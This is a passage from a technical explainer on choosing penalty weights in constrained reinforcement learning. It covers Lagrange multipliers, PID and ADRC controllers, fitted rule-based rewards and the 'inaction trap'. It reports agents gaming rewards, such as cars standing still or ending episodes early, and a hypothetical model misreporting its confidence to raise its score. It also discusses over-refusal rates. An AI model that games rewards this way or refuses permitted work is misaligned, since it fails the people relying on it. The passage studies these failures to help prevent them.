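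Plotting reward against violations shows how much reward a stricter limit on violations would lose. In a task where a robot moves in a circle, lowering the limit below about 20 violations per episode sharply reduced the reward, while raising it above 20 gained little, so a limit near 20 is a natural choice. For a hopping robot, the curve was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

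To pick a weight from the plot, a designer with a budget can discard every weight that exceeds it and take the one with the highest reward among the rest. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses the opposite order: it keeps the weights whose return isn't clearly below the return without a penalty, and picks the one with the fewest violations. That rule protects task performance and may leave more violations than a safety requirement allows. Either way, the designer should leave a margin, because repeated runs with the same weight can differ widely. If the curve jumps across the budget, as it did between policies A and C in the earlier example, no fixed weight will land on it. (The same kind of sweep can set the safety coefficient in training with probabilistic logic shields.)

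### The Lagrange multiplier update

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that training raises when violations exceed the budget and lowers when they fall below it. The update comes from the dual problem of finding the weight that minimises $d(\lambda)$, the highest value of $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - B)$ that any policy can reach with a budget of $B$. Raising $\lambda$ slightly changes this expression at a rate of $-(J_c(\pi) - B)$. The best policy may also change a little, but it is already at the maximum, so a small change in it has almost no effect on the value. The slope of $d$ is therefore $B - J_c(\pi)$. Moving $\lambda$ against this slope by a step size $\eta$, and never letting it fall below zero, gives

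$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - B)\right).$$

In practice, the training program updates the multiplier without first finding the best policy for the current weight. It repeatedly collects a batch of attempts, measures the average violation, updates the multiplier, and takes a policy-gradient step with the new weight. The same update is standard in constrained training of language models, according to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026).

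Suppose the budget is 1 violation per drive, the step size is 0.1, and the multiplier starts at 0. If successive batches average 5, 4, 2 and 0.5 violations, they differ from the budget by +4, +3, +1 and −0.5. The multiplier rises to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, then falls to 0.75.

Solving for the exact multiplier at each update, instead of taking small steps, can make it jump between zero and its maximum. For a fixed policy with average violation $J_c$ and budget $B$, the part of the objective that depends on the multiplier is $\lambda(B - J_c)$. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that because this term is linear in $\lambda$, its exact minimum is always at one extreme. With a budget of 1, an average of 1.01 violations would send the multiplier to its maximum, and 0.99 would send it to zero. The paper adds a quadratic term to make the change gradual.

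Even with small steps, the multiplier doesn't always settle. In the earlier example, training favours policy A when the multiplier is below 5/3 and policy C when it is above. With a budget of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.2 after A's three violations and falls by 0.1 when C has no violations. Once the multiplier reaches 1.6, training produces A once and C twice, then repeats. Over a full cycle, the policies average out to the best mix of the two, but a designer who keeps only the last policy gets either A or C.

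### Overshoot and oscillation

The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it lags behind the current ones. In the example, it rises from 0.7 to 0.8 even though violations have already fallen from 5 to 2. It keeps rising as long as violations exceed the budget, so it peaks just as they reach it. The penalty is then largest when no further reduction is needed, and violations keep falling.

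The multiplier falls slowly. If the right weight were 0.5 and violations stayed at 0.5 per drive, the multiplier would take five more updates to fall from 0.75 to 0.5, and the agent would be too cautious until then. The multiplier would keep falling until violations exceeded the budget again, and by then it could be too low. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, violations and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind.

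Changing the step size replaces one problem with another. A step of 0.01 would give multipliers of 0.04, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.075, which might barely affect the policy. A step of 1 would give 4, 7, 8 and 7.5. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole gradient by $1 + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier, to keep large multipliers from causing huge updates. But when $\lambda$ is 8, this reduces the task reward's influence to a ninth of its original level, so the agent learns little about the task.

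In tests with a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, larger step sizes made the swings in violations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the robot also earned less reward. In a related task, a step size of 0.1 made the multiplier jump between its extremes from one update to the next.

### Proportional and derivative terms

Engineers have long dealt with similar lags in thermostats and motors by using PID controllers. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. The ordinary multiplier update is the integral part, because it adds up past errors. Stooke and colleagues add the other two:

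$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current violation minus the budget, $I$ is the running total of these differences (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the increase in violations since the last update, or zero if they fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term.

With $K_I$ at 0.1, adding a proportional term of 0.1 changes the earlier sequence as follows:

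| Violations per drive | Difference from budget | Integral term only | With the proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | +3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 |

The penalty now reaches 0.8 at the first update instead of the third, and it begins to fall while violations are still above the budget.

The derivative term raises the weight when violations increase, even before they exceed the budget. If the next batch averaged 0.9 violations, the first two terms would give a weight of 0.73. A derivative term with a coefficient of 0.1 would add 0.04 for the increase from 0.5 to 0.9, for a total of 0.77.

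Stooke and colleagues tested these controllers with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude in four tasks and averaged four runs per setting. For every $K_I$ below 0.1, the proportional term reduced the total excess violation during training. On the four-legged robot, it removed most of the oscillation for $K_I$ above 0.0001, and the reward stayed relatively high for $K_I$ below 0.1. The designer could therefore misjudge the step size by a large factor and still get a good result. In another task with the same robot, the derivative term eliminated the remaining overshoot.

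*CSPO* (2026) notes that the improvement requires more settings. Noise in the violation estimate also affects the weight immediately through the proportional term, and Stooke and colleagues had to smooth the proportional and derivative inputs.

### Active disturbance rejection

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a newer controller than PID, to adjust the penalty weight.

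First, the controller doesn't aim at the final budget straight away. It follows a target that starts at the current level of violations and gradually tightens. If violations start at $v_0$ with no upward or downward trend, the target after $t$ units of training time is

$$B + (v_0 - B)(1 + ct)\,e^{-ct},$$

where $c$ sets the speed. With 5 violations at the start, a budget of 1 and $c = 0.1$, the target is 3.9 after 10 units, 1.8 after 30 and 1.2 after 50. The multiplier therefore doesn't build up a large total while the agent is still a beginner.

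The second addition is an *observer*, a small calculation that estimates changes in violations caused by something other than the penalty, such as the agent discovering a faster but riskier route. The controller adjusts the penalty weight to cancel those changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that both the ordinary multiplier and the PID version are special cases of their update.

They tested the three methods with four reinforcement-learning algorithms. In CarPush a simulated car pushes an object to a goal, and in RacecarGoal a racing car drives to one. The table gives the share of training during which violations exceeded the limit:

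| Algorithm and task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate every time, but the gains with DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal were small. The PPO results also varied a lot across five random seeds, with standard deviations of 11 to 25 percentage points. The paper's headline 74% reduction in violations is a best case.

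In a separate test with PPO on RacecarGoal, the full method exceeded the limit 33% of the time, compared with 79% for PID. The rate rose to 65% without the gradual target and to 54% without the automatic setting of the observer. Much of the benefit thus seems to come from tightening the budget slowly, which a designer could also do with a simpler controller.

The method still needs some tuning, since changing one of its constants from 0.01 to 1 raised the share from 20% to 70%. PID reached 79%, but with only a single setting in this comparison. Fewer violations can also mean less task reward, so the final policies matter too. On a swimming robot trained with PPO, ADRC cut the violation rate from 28% to 14%, while the reward fell only from 30.1 to 29.4.

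### Fixed weights against automatic ones

After their sweep, Spoor and colleagues used the curves to choose the best fixed weight for each of two violation limits per task. They compared it with the ordinary multiplier update and with a PID controller that had no derivative term. The table counts results over the 16 combinations of task and limit, using averages over ten seeds:

| Method | Average violations within the limit | Highest reward among methods within the limit |
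|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight from the sweep | 9 | 2 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 12 | 7 |
| PID without a derivative term | 9 | 6 |

In the remaining case, no method met the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, because the best method changed with the limit even within a single task. Some differences are also tiny. For example, two methods missed a limit of 25 with averages of about 25.5.

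The fixed weights did worse than one might expect after a thorough sweep. In the circle task, the chosen weight produced an average of only 4.75 violations against a limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues attribute the poor results to smoothing in the curves they used to choose the weights. The comparison therefore reflects the difficulty of choosing a weight from a noisy plot more than the performance of the best fixed weight. A well-chosen fixed weight could clearly beat the automatic methods. At the looser limit, one running robot earned 4,089 with a fixed weight, compared with 2,940 and 3,366 with the automatic methods.

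The sweep also takes far more computation. Each run took about 23 core-hours (hours of work for one processor core), so 25 weights with ten seeds took about 5,750 core-hours per task, compared with about 230 for ten runs with an automatic multiplier. However, a sweep gives the whole curve, which can be used for any budget, while an automatic method must be rerun whenever the budget changes. If the budget is clear, a sensible compromise is to find the approximate weight with a multiplier and then test a few fixed values around it.

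There is less evidence about the starting value. A multiplier that starts too low makes the penalty weak early in training. If the right weight is 10 and violations stay 4 above the budget, a multiplier with a step size of 0.1 takes 25 updates to rise from 0 to 10. Spoor and colleagues started every multiplier at 1. Stooke and colleagues started at 0 in their reward-scale tests, although they note that 1 is the obvious choice once $\beta$ has balanced the gradients. Neither study's comparison shows how much the starting value matters.

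### Fitting weights to ranked examples

OpenAI used a cheaper way to set penalty weights for language models. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke their safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains an apology" or "contains disallowed content". A second language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

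$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. A negative $w_i$ is a penalty.

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them according to the policy. For each pair in which one answer should beat the other, the fitting program minimises

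$$\max\left(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\right).$$

This *hinge loss* is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose a request calls for a refusal, and the helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 1 point and a harmful answer 3. With a penalty of $p$ for harmful content, the loss is $\max(0, 3 - p)$, so the penalty must be at least 3 to bring the loss to zero. That covers the 2 points that the harmful answer gains in helpfulness, plus the margin of 1. Fitting the penalty thus automates the estimate of how much reward a violation gains.

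Each type of request has only about 20 weights, and fitting them doesn't involve reinforcement learning, so it takes a few minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per type were enough for a low error rate. Before training, the designer can also check on held-out examples whether the total reward ranks the answers correctly.

In human evaluations, the resulting model avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and didn't refuse 97.0% of acceptable requests. A model trained on human safety judgements scored 100% and 84.7% on the same two measures.

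Mu and colleagues also compared the fitted weights with weights that they set by hand, using a smaller model:

| Weights | Avoided unsafe content | Did not refuse acceptable requests | Refused in the right style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand, from −1 to 1 | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

(The paper's own table appears to have two of its column headings swapped, and these figures follow the accompanying text.)

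The fitted weights caused fewer needless refusals and gave a better balance overall, but the hand-set weights were safer. The fitted weights rank a fixed set of examples correctly, but this doesn't guarantee how the model will behave after training, because reinforcement learning can find high-scoring answers unlike any of those examples.

### A new penalty for every group

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a different penalty for each group of attempts in GRPO. Its language models write slogans, stories and other creative text under rules such as a word limit. One model scores the quality of the writing, and another checks whether the text satisfies every rule. The training program then subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from the reward of each answer that breaks a rule, with $\delta$ just large enough to give all of these answers a negative advantage.

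Let a group have $n$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, of which $k$ break a rule, and let $r_{\max}$ be the highest score among those $k$. After the penalty, that answer scores $r_{\max} - \delta$, and the group mean is $(\sum r_i - k\delta)/n$. Requiring the answer to be at least $\gamma$ below the mean gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum r_i}{n - k}.$$

Suppose three answers score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a rule, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is then (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The new scores are 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, and the GRPO advantages are +1.39, −0.46 and −0.93. Training therefore discourages the violating answer, but it discourages the third answer more, even though that one broke no rule. The method ensures that violations get a negative advantage but doesn't rank them below every answer that complies.

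If every answer in a group breaks a rule, $n - k$ is zero and no penalty can work. The program discards such groups and draws new prompts. It also discards groups whose scores are all very high or all very low.

On a model with 32 billion parameters, RLMR did better than a plain average of the two normalised scores:

| Method | Writing quality (WritingBench) | Complex instructions (ComplexBench) | Checkable instructions (IFEval) |
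|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without discarding groups | 7.34 | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| Full RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The new penalty accounts for most of the improvement in following instructions, and discarding groups accounts for most of the improvement in writing. On one of the three other models, RLMR scored 52.4% on complex instructions, compared with 53.9% for the average. The average gave both scores equal weight, and a sweep might have found a better fixed weight.

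RLMR discourages every violation, whereas a Lagrange multiplier method allows violations up to a set budget. RLMR therefore suits a firm word limit, but not a rule that the designer will let the model break occasionally.

### Annealing

Annealing changes a weight or a budget gradually during training. The moving target in ADRC anneals the budget, which has the advantage that the final budget is still the one the designer stated. Annealing a weight still requires the designer to choose its final value.

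Xu and colleagues anneal the weights of their medical model in response to its progress. The weight of each reward contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\alpha \max(0,\ T - \bar s)\right),$$

where $\bar s$ is the current average score, $T$ is the target and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. With $\alpha = 2$, a score 0.5 below the target multiplies the weight by 2.7, and the factor falls to 1 as the score reaches the target. Two more factors raise the weight when the model does badly on a reward and lower it when the reward largely duplicates others. In practice, the weights on helpfulness and honesty started high and declined smoothly.

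Their earlier method adjusted the weights so that every reward contributed equally to the total. The model learned formatting quickly, so the method cut the weight on formatting and raised it on medical reasoning, which the model couldn't yet improve. Formatting then got worse, its weight went up again, and the cycle repeated. On 100 difficult medical questions, doctors found 21 severe errors with the equal-contribution method and 9 with the newer one. Removing the progress factor made the honesty score decline during training.

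### Several weights at once

Sweeps become impractical when there are several rules. Two rules with 25 possible weights each make 625 combinations. With ten seeds and 23 core-hours per run, that is about 144,000 core-hours, compared with 5,750 for one rule. Tuning the weights one at a time takes less compute but can give the wrong answer when rules overlap. If a penalty for unnecessary braking and a penalty for slow progress both apply to the same behaviour, raising one weight changes the best value of the other.

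Lagrange multipliers avoid a grid search over penalty weights because a single training run can adjust one multiplier per rule, but the designer has to choose a budget for each rule. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* normalises the multipliers so that one rule can dominate the update when necessary without making training unstable. PID control adds up to three constants per rule unless the rules share them, which is reasonable only if their violation scores are on similar scales.

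Fitting weights to ranked examples handles many rules best, since fitting about 20 weights takes minutes. The examples must cover the important conflicts between rules, and someone has to decide which answer or drive in each pair is better. For a car, the designer could use a rulebook to rank simulated drives. The fitted weights would then be the starting point for a few full training runs.

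## Keeping the agent from doing nothing

A penalty weight that suits a trained agent can be far too high for a beginner. Suppose an agent can either act or do nothing. Acting completes the task with probability $p$, which pays 1, and breaks a rule with probability $q$, which costs $\lambda$. Doing nothing pays 0. The average reward for acting is

$$p - \lambda q,$$

so the agent earns more by doing nothing whenever $\lambda q$ exceeds $p$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $q = 0.2$, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time earns 0.6 on average by acting. Early in training, $p$ is near zero. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time loses 0.19 on average by acting, and any penalty weight above 0.05 makes inaction the better choice.

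Inaction is also easy to learn because an agent can avoid violations by doing nothing, but may need a long series of correct actions to succeed. Li and Shi call the result the *inaction trap*. A Lagrange multiplier can make it worse because an untrained agent often breaks rules, which raises the multiplier when success is least likely.

### Why the agent doesn't recover

An agent that has stopped acting gets no practice, so $p$ stays low. The policy gradient also fades. If one parameter sets the probability of acting, $a$, through the logistic curve, the average reward is $a(p - \lambda q)$ and its slope is

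$$a(1-a)(p - \lambda q).$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 when the agent acts half the time and 0.0099 when it acts 1% of the time. Even if acting became worthwhile, the gradient towards it would be about 25 times smaller for the agent that rarely acts.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this collapse in language models that could answer a question or decline. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one, and 0 for declining. Here $q = 1 - p$, so answering has a positive expected reward when $p$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering every question would give a negative average reward.

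The model stopped answering the easy questions too. In all three runs, its median probability of answering on 500 held-out easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run where Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, so the penalties on those questions had evidently taught the model to decline in general.

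A KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting behaviour, didn't prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's gradient contains the same factor, $a(1-a)$, so it shrinks along with the reward gradient. In a single run, a larger model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and took about 6,000 more to start answering again.

Lowering the penalty weight may come too late under GRPO. If only one attempt in a group contains an answer, and that answer is wrong, normalizing the rewards cancels the weight, as it does when only the violation score varies.

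Che and colleagues address this by making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. After training, the system declines to answer when its reported confidence is too low. With the smaller model, the share of easy questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The reward for a correct answer has to be large enough, because if the model were scored only on the honesty of its confidence, one that is right 40% of the time could raise its score by always answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. The approach also requires that mistakes during training do no harm, so it suits quiz questions and simulators but not real roads.

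### Cars that stop or give up

The simplest driving reward with a collision penalty is −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, so a car can earn the maximum by never moving into traffic. In the simulated tests of *DriveMind* (2025), a car trained on this reward with PPO averaged 0.43 km/h and never completed a route.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested the same reward with a different algorithm. The car collided in 8.3% of training episodes, compared with 19% for the paper's own method, but it covered only 14 metres per episode, compared with 1,347. The paper reports 131 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.6, though dividing collisions per episode by distance gives a smaller gap, about 6 compared with 0.14. The paper describes the short distance as suppressed movement, but the car averaged 15 km/h, fast enough to cover 14 metres in about three seconds. It may instead have been ending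 its episodes early, since straying more than 3 metres from the lane centre ended an episode without a penalty.

A reward can also encourage the car to stand still. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car with PPO on a popular reward that sums terms for speed, position and direction. With larger training batches, the car's driving score fell from 34 to 2. It had learned to stand still on many routes, because it still received good position and direction rewards while stationary.

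Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a reward for the percentage of the route completed, which is multiplied by a factor below 1 for minor violations. This factor must stay above zero for violations that an untrained policy can't avoid, such as uncomfortable movements, or the policy would get no reward. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point. This small penalty works because the car also loses the chance to earn reward on the rest of the route. Since the whole route is worth 100 points, a car that completes more than 1% of it before crashing still gets more reward than one that never starts, provided it avoids minor violations. With the larger batches, this reward raised the driving score to 38.

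### Credit for keeping the rules

Li and Shi, who work at the company Pine AI and the University of Washington, designed RLVP for language-model agents that make phone calls and handle support requests. The method keeps the task reward and adds four things:

- A rule checker, which is an ordinary program with no learned parts, penalises the individual action that breaks a rule.
- The same checker gives a credit when the agent does something a rule requires, such as reading a file before overwriting it.
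- A few scripted demonstrations show the agent compliant behaviour early in training.
- Once the agent reliably keeps the rules, training phases out the penalties and credits. This is the annealing step.

If acting earns a credit $\beta$ with probability $c$, its average reward is $p + \beta c - \lambda q$. In the earlier example, with $p = 0.01$ and $\lambda q = 0.2$, a credit of 1 makes acting better than doing nothing if the agent earns it more than 19% of the time.

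Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a real computer shell. The rules prohibited destructive commands, such as deleting a database. The results are averages over five training runs of a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Measure | Task reward only | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
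| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

Inaction can't explain the drop in violations, because the agent did more useful work. Violations per productive action fell from about 0.93 to 0.05. The difference in task success is well within the variation between runs. However, success was so low under both methods that the test can't show whether the penalties would reduce a capable agent's success.

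Agents trained only on the task reward solved simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service but broke rules in nearly every episode. For models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, RLVP nearly eliminated violations while keeping success high.

### Four design rules

Penalties should target specific actions rather than a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by taking no steps. Li and Shi argue for this rule but don't test it separately. It still allows some penalties for slowness. If a car loses points for each second that passes, it can't avoid the penalty by waiting, although it might by ending the episode.

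**Training on the penalty alone can teach the model to do nothing.** Li and Shi trained a model with 30 billion parameters to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. When they trained it only on a penalty for invalid steps, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid errors by not attempting the proof. When they added a credit for progress, one run reached 100% success, but the other two still collapsed. Training did not collapse with any of three kinds of credit used without a penalty. The comparison didn't include a penalty combined with only the task reward, so the evidence that a task reward prevents the collapse comes from the other experiments.

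**Pairing each penalty with a credit for the compliant action can help the agent learn.** On the simpler tasks, the full method reliably produced agents that both succeeded and kept the rules, but penalties without credits or demonstrations didn't. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the credit, but a separate test on chains of file operations removed only the credit. Without it, more updates taught the agent nothing, and its final success was lower.

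**The agent needs to be able to reach the compliant behaviour and unable to fake it.** Li and Shi built a task in which the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its instructions, so it never earned credit for complying. Every method that relied only on rewards ended at zero success, but a single scripted demonstration led to perfect success on new examples.

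To test the second half of this rule, they replaced the rule checker with the model's own judgement of whether it had complied. The model caught every violation, but about 6% of its judgements were false alarms. In a customer-service task, training with these judgements resulted in 0.94 violations per episode and 0% task success, compared with 0.38 violations and 33% success with the rule checker. The 33% is uncertain because its standard deviation across three runs was 47 points, which is what one run with 100% success and two with 0% would give.

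Annealing the penalties and credits helped on the file operations, where keeping them in place led to long, overcautious episodes and lower final success. It made no clear difference in theorem proving, where the credit directly measured progress. But once the penalty is gone, the reward no longer discourages violations that help the task.

Even specific, checkable rules can cause inaction if they have little to do with the task. Li and Shi trained an agent on a simulated airline help desk with general rules, such as confirming before making a change, and it soon learned to avoid making changes altogether. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, prevented this, but the agent still did no better on average than one trained only on the task reward.

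Li and Shi wrote most of the rules by hand and chose tasks that stand in for real phone calls, so they expect the mechanism, but not the numbers, to carry over to deployed agents. On the file operations, three general rules based on tool labels and error codes worked almost as well as the handwritten ones. The general rules may not work as well where tools lack such clear labels.

### NormGym

Penalties had a much worse effect in tests in *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The agent enters a small simulated community, such as a café, and has to reach two goals without breaking an unstated norm. The 50 norms are arbitrary, such as using only a certain door or alternating between moving and waiting. A red cross appears on any agent that breaks the norm.

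Reaching each goal pays 10, a violation costs 20, a collision costs 5, and each step costs 0.1. For each norm, Li and colleagues trained a new network with Q-learning instead of a policy gradient, but the agent faces the same choice between acting and waiting. They tested two network designs, a plain one and a convolutional one, with and without the penalties for violations and collisions:

| Network | Penalties | Task success | Both goals reached without a violation |
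|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The penalties removed most of the task success and barely improved compliance. The gains in the last column are two and six episodes out of 150. With penalties, the agents waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they waited the whole time.

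The reward makes waiting attractive. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so the penalties for waiting forever add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, half the penalty for one violation. An agent that breaks the norm twice on its way to both goals gains 20 and loses 40, so it would do better to wait. An untrained agent that moves at random may do even worse.

Li and colleagues then added 6 points for each move towards the goal and subtracted 6 for each move away, which got the agents moving again but did not teach them the norm. Task success rose to 39.0% for the plain network and 54.7% for the convolutional one, but only 8.7% and 7.3% of episodes, respectively, achieved both goals with no violation.

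### Why the two studies differ

In RLVP, penalties reduced violations without making the agent passive, while in NormGym they mostly stopped the agent from acting. The designs differ in several ways that could explain this:

| Design choice | RLVP | NormGym |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pretrained language model | Untrained network |
| Rules | Defined in terms of recognisable actions | Arbitrary and hidden from the agent |
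| Credit for compliance | Yes | No |
| Demonstrations | Yes | No |
| Effect of keeping the rule | Doesn't determine whether the task succeeds | Rules out the shortest route |
| Training runs | Three to five in most comparisons | One per norm and network |

Neither study varied these choices one at a time across both settings, so the studies don't show which choice matters most. The hidden norm is probably a large part of the difficulty. When Li and colleagues told the language model GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it reached both goals without a violation in 90.7% of episodes, compared with 44.0% when it had to infer the norm. The missing credit probably matters too, because NormGym's penalty discourages a wrong move without making the right one more attractive than waiting.

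### Introducing the penalty gradually

A designer can reduce the agent's incentive to do nothing by keeping the penalty small until the agent starts to succeed. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) increases every penalty weight linearly from zero to its final value. This is simple, but an agent that learns slowly may face the full penalty before it can do the task. In *GeCCo* (2025), the penalty scale for the walking robot also starts at zero, but it rises only when the robot completes enough of the task to advance to harder levels.

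Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, adjust the penalty separately for each question. They wanted language-model agents to stop making unnecessary calls to search engines and other tools, without discouraging the calls that hard questions require. If $d$ is the share of attempts in a group that fail, each attempt's reward is multiplied by

$$d + (1-d)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 1 for an attempt with no excess tool calls and falls towards 0 as they increase. Suppose a correct attempt has $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If only 1 of 16 attempts succeeds, it keeps 97% of its reward. If 15 succeed, it keeps 53%.

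On knowledge questions, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 51.6 with the complete method and 46.8 with GRPO, and it made 2.08 tool calls per question instead of 2.87. On mathematics, it also scored higher with the complete method but made about as many calls as with GRPO. These results don't isolate the effect of the adjusted penalty, because the method has other parts, including a requirement that at least two attempts in each group use no tools. The formula also has a flaw that Alcaraz identified in multiplied rewards generally. Chen and colleagues give a badly formatted attempt a reward of −1, and excess tool calls bring that reward closer to zero, which reduces the penalty for bad formatting.

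A penalty that rises during training is the reverse of RLVP's annealing. The low initial penalty helps keep an untrained agent from learning to do nothing, and the rule still applies at the end of training, but the agent may first learn habits that it later has to unlearn. RLVP discourages violations from the start and relies on credits and demonstrations to keep the agent active.

### Signs in the training logs

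Total reward is a poor guide to whether an agent has stopped acting. In NormGym, the average return with penalties rose from large negative values to between −25 and −21, which looks like learning. An agent that waits through a 200-step episode scores −20. Che and colleagues saw the same pattern, with reward rising towards zero as their model stopped answering. A designer should therefore work out the score for doing nothing before training starts, and plot task success, violations and activity separately:

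| What the logs show | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Violations and task success fall together | The penalty outweighs the chance of success | Lower the penalty weight, or raise it only as success improves |
| Episodes get shorter and success falls | The agent gains by giving up | Penalise giving up, or make continuing worth more |
| The agent waits more and success falls | Waiting costs less than trying | Reward progress, or end episodes that stall |
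| Reward levels off at the score for doing nothing | The agent has almost stopped acting | Return to an earlier checkpoint and use a weaker penalty |
| No attempt contains the required action | There is nothing for a credit to reinforce | Add demonstrations |

Shorter episodes are a good sign if the success rate holds steady, since the agent may have become more efficient. Violation counts should be reported with a measure of activity, such as kilometres driven or commands issued. Ending stalled episodes, as *GeCCo* does after eight seconds without progress, discourages inactivity only if the agent expects to earn more reward by continuing.

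Activity can also fall for reasons unrelated to penalties. In an early training run in *ParaVT* (2026), a video-analysis agent went from 2.5 tool calls per attempt to none within seven training steps, with no penalty in the reward. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) traces a similar decline to failed attempts containing more tool-call text than successful ones, which makes training discourage tool calls in general. The paper's remedy raises the advantages of tool-call text until their average in each group is no longer negative. A short run with the penalty weight set to zero can show whether the penalty is causing the decline. If activity still falls, lowering the penalty won't fix it.

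## Training a perception model on the mixed reward through a simulator

Fan and colleagues trained an object detector on a mixed reward. They connected the detector to a hand-written controller in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and the controller drove the car using the detector's output. They updated the detector based on the resulting rule violations and kept the controller fixed.

### The training loop

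The detector is Pix2Seq, which outputs its detections one token at a time, much as a language model outputs text. Each object is described by five tokens, four for the edges of its box and one for its class. With 384 possible positions and 80 classes, the vocabulary has 464 tokens. During reinforcement learning, Pix2Seq samples each token instead of picking the most probable one.

Fan and colleagues first trained the detector on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each 0.1-second time step of the reinforcement learning then goes as follows:

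1. CARLA produces a camera image, and the detector samples boxes and classes.
2. Depth measurements turn the flat boxes into three-dimensional objects with a position, size and speed.
3. The controller works out the highest speed that keeps the required clearance from every reported object in its lane, and accelerates or brakes accordingly. It doesn't steer.
4. CARLA moves the car and the surrounding traffic forward.
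5. The rules for collisions, clearance, unnecessary braking and progress score the true state of the simulated world.

Each run lasts 100 steps, or ten seconds. Training has 20 epochs of five runs each, so the detector learns from about 17 minutes of simulated driving.

After the runs, the training program moves the detector's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t \sum_j r_{t,j}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid s_t),$$

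where $s_t$ is the image at step $t$, $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token and $r_{t,j}$ is the reward for that token. The reward is

$$r = \beta\, r_{pc} + (1-\beta)\, r_{rb}.$$

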